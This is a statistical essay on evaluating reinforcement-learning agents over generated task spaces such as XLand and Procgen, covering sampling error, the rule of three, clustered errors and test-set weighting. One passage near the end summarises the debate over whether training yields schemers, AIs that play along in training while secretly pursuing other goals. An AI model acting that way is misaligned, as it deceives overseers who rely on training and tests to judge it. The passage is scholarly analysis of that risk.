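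Procgen, a collection of 16 video games with automatically generated levels, is an example of a generator limited by its seeds. According to the documentation of DI-engine, a reinforcement-learning library that includes Procgen, users choose the lowest seed and the number of levels, and these two settings determine the set of possible levels. Setting the number to 0 gives "unlimited levels".

The true number is about 4.3 billion (2³²) levels per game, according to a reply in *Do evalution levels appear in training phase?*, a forum thread about a Procgen competition. The code may differ from the post, and if it uses only the non-negative half of its 32-bit numbers, each game has half as many levels. At the speed and episode length used for XLand above, one attempt at all 4.3 billion would take about two and a half years, compared with 2 × 10⁴¹ years for XLand.

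The reply adds that repeats are unlikely with so many levels, which is true of any particular draw but not of a large set of draws. After a million random levels, the next one has about a 1 in 4,300 chance of being a repeat. But by the birthday problem, a set of random levels is more likely than not to contain at least one repeat once it reaches about 77,000 levels.

A seed limit can make N much smaller without making the test set more informative. If XLand's world generator used a single 32-bit seed, for example, it would reach only about one in 600,000 of the 2.5 × 10¹⁵ landscapes of 9 by 9 tiles. We could then report a much larger sampling fraction for the same test results, but we would know no more about the agent, because the landscapes that the seeds miss would be no different in kind from the ones they reach.

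The limit applies only to a single run of the generator. XLand's generator can also mutate an existing world to make a similar one. For its test worlds, DeepMind started with an open room and mutated it repeatedly, keeping worlds that an agent in training could solve sometimes but not too often. If each mutation uses a new 32-bit seed, ten mutations allow 2³²⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁶, sequences of seeds, so the seed size is no longer a restriction.

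The second version of XLand has a firmer limit, a fixed pool of 25 billion training tasks. The 1,000 generated test tasks were kept out of training, so they presumably lie outside the pool. If N is the size of the pool, the sampling fraction is then zero, because the test set contains none of the pool's tasks.

A task in the pool isn't completely fixed, either. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, a training episode gives the agent one to six trials at a task. The world resets between trials, but the agent keeps its memory, and it starts each trial facing a random direction. An agent with six trials can use the first few to experiment, but an agent with only one has to succeed straight away. The same task with a different number of trials is arguably a different problem, and counting each version separately would turn 25 billion tasks into 150 billion.

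### Tasks that nobody can solve

Some generated tasks are impossible, and an agent that fails one is not at fault. The share of impossible tasks varies a lot between generators. *Avalon* (Albrecht, Fetterman and colleagues, 2022) describes a 3D survival game whose generator places food behind cliffs, chasms, locked doors and predators. At least five people played each of 1,000 generated test levels in virtual reality. Players reported some levels as practically impossible, but the researchers found that only one of them was. One in 1,000 is compatible with a true rate of impossible levels between about 0.003% and 0.6%.

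In *Endless Terminals*, Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026) had language models write tasks for agents that work on a computer's command line, along with the files each task needs and the tests that check the result. To find out which tasks were solvable, they gave OpenAI's o3 model 16 attempts at each and kept those it solved at least once. This removed roughly half of the candidates and left 3,255.

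Failing 16 times doesn't prove that a task is impossible. If o3 has a 5% chance of solving a task on each attempt, it will fail all 16 about 44% of the time. With a 1% chance, that rises to about 85%. The filter therefore removes many hard tasks along with the broken ones, and "solvable" here means solvable by o3. Filtering with a stronger model would have kept more of the hard tasks. o3 solved about half of the remaining tasks on every attempt.

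Discarding half of the tasks as impossible makes very little difference to N, since half of 4 × 10⁵⁰ is still 2 × 10⁵⁰. It doesn't change the sampling fraction of a random test set, because the same share of the test tasks will be impossible, so n and N shrink together. But it makes a large difference to the score, because a flawless agent gets 50% if half of the test tasks are impossible.

### The effective number of tasks

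So far every task has counted as one, however rarely the generator produces it. Ecologists have a standard way around this for counting species, which also works for tasks. If the generator produces task i with probability pᵢ, the entropy of its output is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

and the effective number of tasks is e^H. When all N tasks are equally likely, this comes to exactly N. Otherwise it is smaller.

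Suppose a generator can make 1,000,001 tasks. Half the time it produces the same simple task, and the other half it picks at random from the remaining million. The effective number of tasks is 2,000. If it produces the simple task 90% of the time, the effective number drops to about 5.5.

This problem is extreme in DiscoGen, where one of the 14 subject areas contains about 98% of the tasks. If we drew tasks uniformly, the effective number of subject areas would be at most 1.2. If we first picked an area uniformly and then a task within it, the effective number would be 14, although the possible tasks are the same.

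The effective number of tasks can understate the number of tests needed. In the example with 5.5 effective tasks, one draw in ten comes from the other million tasks, and the agent might fail on all of them. Six tests would have a roughly even chance of including none of these tasks.

Entropy also ignores similarity. It treats two tasks that differ by one tile as being just as distinct as two that have nothing in common. Dan Friedman and Adji Bousso Dieng proposed a correction in *The Vendi Score* (2022). To use it on n tasks, we:

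1. Give every pair of tasks a similarity between 0 and 1, and put the numbers in an n by n matrix with 1s on the diagonal.
2. Divide the matrix by n and find its eigenvalues, which add up to 1. (The method requires a similarity measure that never makes any of them negative.)
3. Treat the eigenvalues as probabilities and calculate e^H as before.

The score is n if the tasks are all completely different and 1 if they are all identical. If four tasks form two pairs, with a similarity of 0.8 within each pair and 0 between the pairs, the eigenvalues are 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05, and the score is about 2.8.

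The first step is difficult because somebody has to supply the similarities. XLand provides a measure for goals, defining the distance between two goals as the fraction of all combinations of true and false predicates in which one goal gives a reward and the other doesn't. Assume for simplicity that every combination can occur. "Hold the purple sphere" and "hold the yellow sphere" then differ in half of the combinations, so their distance is 0.5. Two unrelated goals that each require three predicates at once have a distance of only about 0.22, because each gives a reward in just one out of eight combinations, and in most combinations neither does.

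By this measure, two unrelated goals are more alike than two goals that differ only in colour. Under XLand's own hold-out rule, the two that differ only in colour count as the same goal. The measure compares reward functions, as its designers intended, but it does not show whether an agent that can do one task can do the other.

### Covering the space

Similarity between tasks can support a much stronger argument against counting them than simply reducing N. Suppose that an agent's scores on two tasks at distance d differ by at most L × d, for some constant L (the score is then called L-Lipschitz). If every possible task lies within distance r of some task we have tested, then we know every untested score to within L × r. The smallest number of tests that achieves this is the covering number of the task space at radius r.

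Suppose a generator has one continuous setting, the steepness of a slope, which runs from 0 to 1. Scores also run from 0 to 1, and L is 2. If we test at 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on up to 0.95, every slope is within 0.05 of a tested one. Provided each of these ten tests measures its score accurately, we then know the agent's score on every slope to within 0.1, even though the sampling fraction is zero because there are infinitely many slopes.

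Covering numbers also multiply as settings are added. A grid with 10 values per setting needs 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 tests for three settings, and 10⁸¹ for the 81 settings that give the height of each tile in a 9 by 9 world. Smoothness makes testing feasible only if few of the settings matter much to the agent's score.

DeepMind claims that XLand is smooth. One theorem by Stooke and colleagues concerns competitiveness, the fraction of rewarding states in which some players get a reward and others don't. Changing one player's goal by a small distance changes competitiveness by at most that distance times 1/(1 − k), where k is the fraction of states in which nobody gets a reward. This multiplier is about 1.3 when k is 0.25 and 100 when k is 0.99. Since competitiveness only runs from 0 to 1, a multiplier of 100 gives no useful limit for goal changes larger than 0.01. Stooke and colleagues also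 proved a similar result for k itself.

For worlds, they have observations but no proof. They took a set of 9 by 9 worlds, made up to 30 small changes to each, and measured how the route lengths between tiles changed. The more the landscape changed, the more the route lengths could change, roughly in proportion. But they report that a few changes to the tiles can alter a world's character a lot.

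None of these results involves an agent. Competitiveness depends only on the goals, and route lengths depend only on the map. An agent's score can change sharply even when these properties barely change. Suppose the purple sphere is on an upper floor with a single ramp leading to it, and we replace the ramp with flat ground. On DeepMind's scale for tile heights, the new world is only 0.1 from the old one, while two 9 by 9 worlds can be up to 9 apart. But the change turns a short walk into an impossible task, unless the agent can build its own ramp from objects in the world.

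The distance between goals is an even worse basis for covering. A goal with three options of three predicates gives a reward in at most three eighths of the combinations, so it is within 0.375 of the goal that never gives a reward. That single goal therefore covers the entire space of such goals at a radius of 0.375, but every agent scores zero on it, so the score gives no information about an agent.

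### Partition testing

Software testers have argued about a version of this problem for decades. In partition testing, they sort inputs into classes and test each class. The obvious alternative is to choose inputs at random. In their 1990 paper *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, Dick Hamlet and Ross Taylor disputed the common expectation that partition testing is far better at finding failures.

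A small calculation shows why. Take 10,000 tasks, of which the agent fails 100, and suppose we can afford 100 tests. If we choose tasks at random, the chance of hitting at least one failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Now divide the tasks into classes and run one test from each:

| Classes | Where the 100 failures are | Chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 classes of 100 tasks | All in one class | 100% |
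| 100 classes of 100 tasks | Half of the tasks in each of two classes | 75% |
| 100 classes of 100 tasks | One in every class | 63% |
| One class of 9,901 tasks, 99 classes of one task | All in the large class | 1% |

Partition testing is perfect when the classes match the failures. It does no better than random choice when the classes are unrelated to the failures, and it can do much worse if the tester also uses most of the tests on tiny classes.

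Hamlet and Taylor concluded that partitions are valuable when testers draw them narrowly around the faults they expect, but that partition testing as people usually practise it gives little reason for confidence when all the tests pass. Elaine Weyuker and Bingchiang Jeng replied in *Analyzing Partition Testing Strategies* (1991), which set out when partition testing does better or worse than random testing. They showed that it is never worse than random testing when the classes are equal in size and each gets the same number of tests. In 1994, Tsong Yueh Chen and Yuen Tak Yu extended this result to classes of different sizes, as long as the tester allocates tests in proportion to class size.

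These replies make partition testing safe to use, but they guarantee only that it is no worse than random testing. To get the 100% in the table, the tester must already know which tasks the agent will fail together, which is what the test was meant to find out. The other methods are circular in the same way. To compute a Vendi score for the agent, we must know which tasks it treats alike, and to use a covering argument, we must know how quickly the agent's score can change. We could take both from the task descriptions, as XLand's distances do, but then we are assuming that the agent's failures follow the descriptions.

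Testers can partly check the assumption by running several tasks from each class, but a few tests will usually miss a rare failure. If an agent fails half of the tasks in a class, three tasks chosen at random will include both a pass and a failure 75% of the time, which shows that the class is mixed. If the agent fails only 1% of the tasks, all three will pass about 97% of the time.

The other way to avoid the circularity, Dijkstra's, is to look at how the mechanism works. Because XLand's network adds up the parts of a goal, we can count the 1,296 ways of writing each three-option goal as one without running any tasks. But we can't infer from the addition whether the agent treats two landscapes or two co-players alike.

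## Why a random sample's size matters and its fraction does not

If we draw the test tasks at random from a stated distribution, we can estimate the agent's failure rate, which is the probability that it fails on a task drawn from that distribution. Unlike partition testing, Vendi scores and covering arguments, this doesn't require knowing which tasks the agent treats alike or how its failures are related. This is the main objection to premise 4 of the counting argument.

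Inference from a random sample works even for the agent with a giant table of unrelated entries, for which the counting argument seemed about right. Suppose we draw 1,000 entries at random and the agent passes 900 of them. If it passed only half of the whole table, we would practically never see such a result, so we can rule that out. The random draw connects the tested tasks to the untested ones, regardless of the agent's structure.

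### The standard error

Suppose the agent fails a fraction p of the tasks. The result of one random test then has a variance of p(1 − p), and the average of n independent tests has a variance n times smaller. The square root of that is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured failure rate and the true one:

√(p(1 − p)/n)

N does not appear in this formula. It comes in only if we sample without replacement, so that no task can come up twice. We then multiply the standard error by the finite-population correction,

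√((N − n)/(N − 1))

which is 0 when we test everything and approaches 1 as N grows. The correction reflects a small gain in efficiency, since we waste no tests on repeats. SAS's *Introduction to Survey Sampling and Analysis Procedures*, part of the manual for a statistics program, advises that it is appropriate to ignore the correction when the sampling fraction is fairly small. Cochran (1953), in *Sampling Techniques*, a classic textbook, likewise calls results for infinite populations "fully adequate" whenever the sample is small relative to the population.

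The table gives the 95% margin of error, which is 1.96 standard errors, for p = 50%, where the margin is largest. At p = 10% the margins would be 40% smaller.

| Task space | N | n | Sampling fraction | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small toy | 10⁶ | 1,000 | 10⁻³ | 3.097 |
| Large toy | 10¹³ | 1,000 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.099 |
| Small toy | 10⁶ | 11,746 | 10⁻² | 0.899 |
| Large toy | 10¹³ | 11,746 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.904 |
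| XLand | 4 × 10⁵⁰ | 11,746 | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁷ | 0.904 |

Making the toy generator ten million times larger widens the margin of error by less than 0.002 points for 1,000 tests and by about 0.005 points for 11,746. DiscoGen's fixed test set of about 74 tasks covers a larger share of its task space than XLand's does, by a factor of about 10³⁷. Neither test set is a random sample, but if both were, the margin would be 11 points for DiscoGen and 0.9 points for XLand.

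Many people find this hard to believe. Smith (2004), in *A Sample/Population Size Activity*, asked 30 statistics students whether a reliable estimate needs a sample of at least 10% of the population, and 53% said this seemed right. She then had them draw samples from populations of 400, 1,000 and 10,000 students, each 40% women. By the formulas above, the share of women in a 10% sample has a standard error of 7.4 points in the smallest population and 1.5 points in the largest, because the sample contains 40 students in one case and 1,000 in the other. A sample of 40 from the largest population has a standard error of 7.7 points, nearly the same as in the smallest. After the exercise, 73% of the class rejected the 10% rule outright.

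The fraction of tasks tested, n/N, does matter for learning whether the agent fails on any task at all, though not for estimating how often it fails. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city where 99% of people report that they have had no burglary, which is much stronger evidence that the city had no burglaries than the same report from 10%.

### Hoeffding's bound and the rule of three

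The margins in the table rely on a normal approximation, which works badly when failures are very rare. Wassily Hoeffding proved a bound in 1963 that needs no approximation. If n independent scores all lie between 0 and 1, the probability that their average is off by t or more is at most

2e^(−2nt²)

Setting this to 5% gives t = 1.36/√n, which is 4.3 points for 1,000 tests and 1.25 points for 11,746. These margins are about 40% wider than the worst-case ones in the table, but they hold for every n and for partial scores as well as passes and failures. In XLand, for example, a partial score could be the share of the 900 timesteps in which the agent earns a reward. Hoeffding also showed that the bound holds when we sample without replacement.

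Solving the bound for the number of tests gives about 18,400 for a margin of one percentage point and about 1.8 million for a tenth of a point, whatever N is. At 50,000 steps a second, the smaller test set would take five and a half minutes to run and the larger about nine hours.

The calculation is simpler if the agent passes every test. An agent with failure rate q passes n independent tests with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So if the true rate were above 3/n, the agent would pass every test in fewer than one random test set in twenty. This is the rule of three, which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend it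 to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications, provided there were more than 30 patients.

After 11,746 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 2.6 × 10⁻⁴, or one failure in about 3,900 tasks. The number of failing tasks can still be very large, since that rate would allow about 10⁴⁷ of them in a space of 4 × 10⁵⁰ tasks. Someone who draws tasks from the same distribution will rarely meet one, but even rare failures may be unacceptable where a single one would be a disaster.

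The rule also works for subgroups. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that researchers in drug trials use it to put an upper limit on the risk for patients of a particular age or sex. In XLand, each co-player appears in 1,678 test tasks, so no failures in the tasks with one co-player would put the failure rate against that co-player below about 0.18%.

Bayesian statisticians object to treating 3/n as an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper limits can be counterproductive when people use them in later calculations, and that different "noninformative" priors can give conflicting advice. Both problems arise if the agent goes on to play a million tasks. At the upper limit, it would fail about 255 of them. After the same clean run, we should expect about 85 failures if we initially considered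 every failure rate equally likely, and about 43 if we used Jeffreys' prior, another common choice for someone without prior information. A tester who plans for 255 failures may reject an agent worth using. None of these figures depends on N.

### What the formulas assume

Most of the difficulty is in getting a sample that the statistics apply to. Cochran compares the problem to a blood test, where a few drops are enough because blood is well mixed. When the material is far from uniform, the way we take the sample becomes critical. In Cochran's harder cases, a surveyor often needs a complete list of the population before drawing from it, and sometimes nobody can make one, as with the fish in a lake. A tester with a generator doesn't need a list, because they can run the generator again. Each run with fresh random choices is a draw with replacement, so the plain formula applies even if the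 generator produces some tasks more often than others.

We must choose the test distribution, and how many tasks to draw from it, before seeing the results. Suppose an agent fails 0.3% of tasks. It has about a 5% chance of passing all of 1,000 random tests. A tester who runs twenty sets of 1,000 and reports only a set with no failures has a 64% chance of finding one. The tester would then use the rule of three to put the failure rate below 0.3% based on 1,000 tests, despite having run 20,000 and seen about 60 failures.

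We must also avoid tuning the agent on the test set. DeepMind used a separate validation set of 2,900 pairs of worlds and games to adjust training. Stooke and colleagues built it in the same way as the test set but left out any world or game too close to a test one. The only test co-players it includes are the one that never moves and the one that acts at random. Using a separate set prevents the automatic part of training from fitting the agent to the test set, but researchers can still do so by hand if they keep whichever version scores best on the test. If 20 versions are equally good and their errors are independent, the best score will be about 1.9 standard errors too high on average. For 1,000 tests, that is up to three percentage points.

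Comparing many agents is less of a problem if we choose them all in advance. Hoeffding's bound for 11,746 tests widens from 1.25 points for one agent to 2.1 points for a thousand agents at once. The 2.1-point bound no longer holds if researchers design each new agent in response to the last one's test score.

Finally, the draws must be independent. XLand's test set isn't a simple random sample, because DeepMind deliberately filled several categories of game evenly. Even with random worlds and games, the draws would not be independent.

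### Seven co-players and 11,746 tasks

The agent plays each of XLand's 1,678 pairs of a world and a game with the same seven co-players. Suppose its average score differs between co-players with a standard deviation of 5 points. If we treat these seven as a random sample to estimate its average score with co-players in general, the choice of co-players alone gives a standard error of 5/√7, or about 1.9 points. The naive formula, which treats all 11,746 tasks as independent, gives 0.46. For this estimate, the 11,746 tasks give about as much precision as 700 independent ones.

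The same thing happens in tests of language models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from an imaginary, infinite collection, then considers questions that come in groups. For example, the reading test DROP has several questions about the same passage, and the mathematics test MGSM has the same question in several languages. A model that misreads a passage will probably get several questions about it wrong, so the second question adds less information than the first.

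Miller's clustered standard error corrects for this. For each pair of questions in the same group, it multiplies the two scores' differences from the overall average and adds the product to the variance. If the scores within groups are unrelated, these products cancel out. If the scores within each group always agree, the group counts as a single observation. With Anthropic's models, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one on DROP, 1.88 times on MGSM and 1.10 times on another reading test, RACE-H. DROP's 9,622 questions therefore give about as much precision as 1,034 independent ones.

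When groups are large, even a tiny correlation between scores in the same group can greatly increase the standard error. For groups of equal size m and a within-group correlation r, the variance of the mean score grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. In the XLand example with p = 50%, a standard deviation of 5 points between co-players corresponds to a correlation of only 0.01. But each co-player's group contains 1,678 tasks, so the variance grows almost eighteenfold and the standard error just over fourfold.

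Repeated episodes of one task also form a group. *evalci (2026)*, a Python library that calculates clustered standard errors, links Miller's factor of three to repeated attempts at one question, but his figure is for questions that share a passage. If the tasks' success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, Miller's formula gives a 60% reduction in variance for playing every task ten times instead of once. Playing ten times as many independently drawn tasks once each would take the same number of episodes and reduce the variance by 90%.

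XLand's tasks overlap in two ways, because tasks can share a co-player or a world and game. Statisticians call this a crossed design. We can split each score into the overall average, an effect of the pair of world and game, an effect of the co-player, and a remainder. The variance of the average score is then

(pair variance)/1,678 + (co-player variance)/7 + (remaining variance)/11,746

Suppose pairs vary much more than co-players do, with a standard deviation of 30 points:

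| Source of variation | Standard deviation | Number sampled | Contribution to the standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of world and game | 30 points | 1,678 | 0.73 points |
| Co-players | 5 points | 7 | 1.89 points |
| Remainder | 40 points | 11,746 | 0.37 points |

The contributions combine as squares, so the total standard error is 2.06 points. Co-players account for only 1% of the variance between tasks but 84% of the variance of the average. Doubling the number of worlds and games reduces the standard error only to 1.98, and adding more can't bring it below 1.89. We would need about 118 co-players to reduce their contribution to the naive 0.46.

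Crossing itself reduces precision. With these figures, the best way to divide the same number of tests is about 650 pairs and 18 co-players, but the standard error is still 1.7 points. Drawing a new world, game and co-player for every test would reduce it to 0.46 points. Crossing still makes sense for DeepMind, because a program generates the worlds and games, while most of the co-players are agents that somebody had to train.

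If we only want to know how the agent does against these seven co-players, we no longer treat them as a sample, so they add nothing to the standard error. It falls to 0.82 points, which is still nearly twice the naive figure because the agent plays each world and game seven times.

### Estimating the effect of a few co-players

The 5 points above are an assumption, but a tester could estimate the real figure from the scores. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model (2026)* describes the standard method, analysis of variance, in a study of how far an AI model's measured preferences depend on the measuring instrument. We calculate how much the averages for each factor vary, work out how much variation the statistical model of the scores predicts, and solve for the unknown variances. The study also applied the calculation to synthetic data with no instrument effect, to find how large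 an effect would appear by chance.

In XLand, we would start with seven averages, one per co-player. With the figures in the table, they would differ by about 1 point even if all the co-players were equally difficult, so a spread of 5 points would be evidence of a co-player effect but a spread of 1 point would not. Seven averages still give only a rough idea of how much co-players vary in general. If co-player effects follow a normal distribution, a measured standard deviation of 5 points is compatible with a true one from about 3 to 11.

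*Safety Under Scaffolding (2026)* shows how large this uncertainty can be. It ran safety tests on language models in different scaffolds, the software that lets a model act as an agent. Using five models, four scaffolds and four benchmarks, it estimated how well the models' relative positions would hold up under other scaffolds and benchmarks, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The estimate was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.88.

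Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, had much more data, including 29,923 runs on nine benchmarks, but only two or three scaffolds for each benchmark. They measured reliability, which is roughly the share of the variance in models' measured scores that reflects lasting differences between the models. On Online-Mind2Web, a web browsing test with 300 tasks, the reliability of the model ranking was 0.148. With infinitely many similar tasks, it would rise to 0.153. Across the nine benchmarks, infinitely many tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10.

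The same data gave reliabilities of 0.935 to 0.994 for rankings of complete systems, each a single model in a single scaffold. These rankings are precise for the systems tested but leave a lot of doubt about how the models would rank in other scaffolds. Similarly, XLand's test set can give precise results for seven co-players but only imprecise ones for the rest.

Rankings are easier to get right than failure rates. A scaffold that helps every model equally doesn't change their order, so Hardy and colleagues' formula for ranking models counts only scaffolds that help some models more than others. But if DeepMind had happened to choose seven easy co-players for XLand, every agent's failure rate would be too low, even if the ranking of the agents were correct.

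The remedy is to sample more of whatever is scarce. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of rankings across different kinds of task from about 0.44 to 0.75. In XLand, co-players are scarce, which the count of 11,746 tasks does not show.

### Unseen tasks and unseen types

Even with random sampling, the counting argument is right that the next task the agent meets will almost certainly be one that nobody has tested. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next draw will be of a new type is the number of types that appear exactly once in the sample, divided by the sample size n. I. J. Good published the estimate in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing.

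To see why, we can remove each draw from the sample in turn and check whether its type appears in the rest. It will be missing only if that type appeared once in the full sample. The share of draws whose type is missing is therefore a good guide to how likely the next draw is to be of a type not yet in the sample.

The answer depends on what we call a type. This is what we should expect from 1,000 random tests of the toy generators, which have 100 goals each:

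| What counts as a type | Small toy | Large toy |
|---|---|---|
| The whole task | 0.999 | 0.9999999999 |
| The goal and the layout | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The goal | 0.00004 | 0.00004 |

If every task is its own type, nearly every type in the sample appears once, and the Good-Turing estimate is almost exactly 1 minus the sampling fraction, which is close to 1. The counting argument's third premise is therefore a special case of the Good-Turing estimate. If we sort tasks by goal instead, each goal appears about ten times and the estimate is close to 0, however many co-players the generator has.

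Both numbers are correct. The first is the probability that the next task will be new, and the second is the probability that it will have a new goal. Neither is the probability that the agent will fail. The giant-table agent could pass every test with a particular goal and still fail the next task with that goal. An agent whose success depends only on the goal will get the same result on a new task as it did on earlier tasks with that goal.

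Good-Turing also depends on independent draws. If we sort XLand's test tasks by co-player, each of the seven types appears 1,678 times and none appears once, so the estimated probability of meeting a new co-player is 0. That estimate is wrong if we care about co-players outside the test set. The tasks were not independent draws of co-players, because DeepMind chose seven and used each in every world and game.

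We can avoid some of the arbitrariness by sorting failures instead of tasks. Suppose a random set of 11,746 tests produces 400 failures, and we sort them by cause, such as losing track of an object or falling off a ledge. If six causes appear exactly once, the estimated probability that the next task will reveal a new cause of failure is 6/11,746, or about 0.05%. Six is a small count, so the true figure could easily be twice as large. Two people might also sort the same failures differently. But the estimate doesn't depend on N, and we sort by what the agent did wrong, so we don't have to guess in advance which tasks it treats alike. If there are no failures, the estimate is 0, which is too optimistic, and the rule of three gives a more useful answer.

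## Which distribution the test tasks come from

A random sample estimates the failure rate for the distribution we drew it from. We still have to choose that distribution, and knowing N doesn't help, because N is only the number of possible tasks and a failure rate also requires a weight for each one. People who use the counting argument usually assign these weights without saying so. If they treat the untested share of the task space as the share we know nothing about, they are weighting every task equally.

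Giving every goal equal weight makes simple goals rare in a test set, which can change the measured failure rate. XLand's limits allow 2,081,388 goals for any six predicates. About 98.7% of them have three options and 1.3% have two. Only one in 9,000 has a single option, and a goal as simple as "hold the purple sphere" comes up about once in 173,000 draws. Suppose an agent fails 20% of one-option goals, which offer no easier alternative, 10% of two-option goals and 5% of three-option goals. Its failure rate is 5.1% if every goal has equal weight, and 11.7% if each number of options has equal weight. Someone who only wants the agent to fetch things should expect a rate closer to 20%.

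### Indifference

People usually defend equal weights with the principle of indifference, under which possibilities get the same probability if we have no reason to favour any of them. In 1889, the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a problem that challenges this principle. He asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. If we choose the chord's two ends at random on the circumference, the answer is 1/3. If we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, the answer is 1/2. If we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle, the answer is 1/4. Each method gives equal weight to a different set of possibilities, and the phrase "random chord" doesn't specify which set to use.

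XLand's goals have the same problem, because we can count them as strings of text or as distinct reward functions. Suppose a goal has the form "X or Y", and X and Y can each be "hold the purple sphere", "be near the yellow cube" or the negation of either. There are 4 × 4 = 16 strings but only nine reward functions:

| Goal | Strings | Reward functions |
|---|---|---|
| Only "hold the purple sphere", or only "be near the yellow cube" | 2 | 2 |
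| Either of the two | 2 | 1 |
| Always true | 4 | 1 |
| Other goals with a negation | 8 | 5 |

If the agent starts away from both objects, it can satisfy every goal that contains a negation by standing still. Suppose it also succeeds when it can choose between the sphere and the cube, but fails when the goal requires one of them in particular. It then fails on 2 of the 16 strings (12.5%) and 2 of the 9 reward functions (22%). If we leave out goals that are always true, as DeepMind did, it fails on 17% of the strings and 25% of the reward functions.

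In the full XLand space, the two ways of counting differ less, because most goals with nine predicates have the same number of spellings, 1,296. But both still give almost all the weight to complicated goals.

Equal weighting is also disputed in a different counting argument in AI safety. Joe Carlsmith's report on scheming, in which an AI plays along during training while secretly pursuing other goals, discusses the argument that training will probably produce a schemer because far more goals lead to scheming than don't. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning falsely predicts that neural networks will memorise their training data and fail on anything new. They blame the principle of indifference, which weights all possibilities equally. Some respondents agree that a uniform distribution over goals is a poor model of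 training, but add that Carlsmith explains the strict version of the argument without endorsing it, and that a looser version may still be weak evidence.

Belrose replied that the most plausible form of indifference for saving the argument, if any could, is the philosopher Michael Huemer's restricted version, together with a realist view of goals that Belrose and Pope reject. Huemer would give equal weights only to the possibilities that are most basic in explaining the rest. In a task generator, those are presumably the random choices inside the program. Weighting them equally makes some tasks much more probable than others, so even Huemer's version doesn't support equal weight per task.

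Testers are in a better position than people who argue about the results of training, because they can choose the distribution themselves.

### How DeepMind filled its test set

The obvious way to generate an XLand game is to pick six predicates at random and combine them into random options. Stooke and colleagues generated 1,000 games this way and measured how competitive and how balanced they were. A game is fully competitive if the players can never earn a reward at the same time. It is fully balanced if recolouring the objects can turn one player's goal into the other's, so that neither player has an easier goal.

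None of the 1,000 games was at the extremes, and the two measures were so strongly correlated that no game was both fully competitive and fully balanced. Some of the most interesting games are both, such as a simple version of capture the flag in which each player wants the same cube on their own floor and off the opponent's. Because none of the 1,000 games was fully competitive, the true rate of fully competitive games is probably below 0.3%, by the rule of three.

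We can see why by looking at two goals with no predicates in common. If the predicates are independent, both goals will sometimes be true together, so the game can't be fully competitive. With one predicate each, competitiveness is 2/3. For full competitiveness, every option of one goal has to contradict every option of the other, and with three options each that means nine contradictions. (If both players drew on the same six predicates, we would expect about half of the games with one option each to be fully competitive. The 1,000 games probably gave each player its own predicates.)

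DeepMind therefore searched for the games it wanted. Its program starts with a random game and a target for competitiveness and balance. It then makes small changes to one player's goal, such as negating a predicate or copying an option from the opponent, and keeps those that bring the game closer to the target. Some targets can't be reached. For example, no game with one option and one predicate has a competitiveness of 0.25 and a balance of 0.75.

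The test set has the same number of games in each category of competitiveness and balance. Within each category, it has equal numbers of games for each number of options and predicates. DeepMind also made the worlds more varied by adding some with features that its generator rarely produced, such as a single central island or a narrow, door-like gap between two areas.

Stooke and colleagues defend this by warning that, with a budget of a few thousand tasks, arbitrary sampling could badly underrepresent the diversity of the space. They have a good point. If one of ten competitiveness categories contained the fully competitive games, an evenly filled test set of 1,678 world-game pairs would include about 168 of them. The same number of naive draws would probably include five or fewer, too few to measure how well the agent does in them.

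The overall score is therefore an average with weights that DeepMind chose. It estimates how well the agent does against seven particular co-players when every category counts equally. It doesn't estimate the failure rate on games from the naive generator, on all possible games weighted equally, or on games that people would choose to play. Stooke and colleagues acknowledge that they have no "ground truth test distribution" to aim for.

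They try to reduce the problem by reporting percentiles as well as averages, since an average can hide failures on a small share of the tasks. For each game, they divide the agent's score by an estimate of the best score that trained agents can reach. The final agent's median ratio was 112%, and its 10th percentile was 82%.

But percentiles depend on the weights too. The agent never earned a reward in about 5% of the test tasks, which humans couldn't solve either. Nearly all of these tasks required the agent to make the co-player hold something or stand on a particular floor. If the test set had contained slightly more than twice as many of them, the agent's 10th percentile would have been 0 instead of 82%.

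As long as we agree on which tasks belong in the space, the worst score across them doesn't depend on how they are weighted. Stooke and colleagues decided against using it because a single impossible task would make it useless as a measure of progress.

### Tasks with no weight at all

No choice of weights can account for tasks that the generator never produces. This is one reason DeepMind wrote 42 test tasks by hand. The training generator is very unlikely to produce some of them and cannot produce others. For example, it always makes worlds where the playable floors are connected, so an agent in training never has to reach a floor without a ramp. Drawing more tasks from this generator therefore gives no direct evidence about worlds without ramps.

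The agent never earned a reward in 6 of the 42 hand-made tasks, or 14%, compared with about 5% of the generated test tasks. Six or more failures would occur only about 2% of the time in 42 random draws with a 5% failure rate. But the designers chose the hand-made tasks because they found them interesting, so 14% does not estimate the failure rate in any larger space of tasks. They also included several versions of some ideas, such as three tasks about keeping a ball from rolling down a slope. Another team's 42 tasks might have given 5% or 40%.

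The individual failures are more informative than the percentage. In two of the six tasks, the agent has to lead a co-player to a particular floor, and the co-player's policy is to follow the agent. The agent still failed, so it may not know how to lead another player. The generated test set could not have shown this, because none of its seven co-players was designed to follow. Its tasks that required getting a co-player onto a floor looked impossible, and with those co-players perhaps they were.

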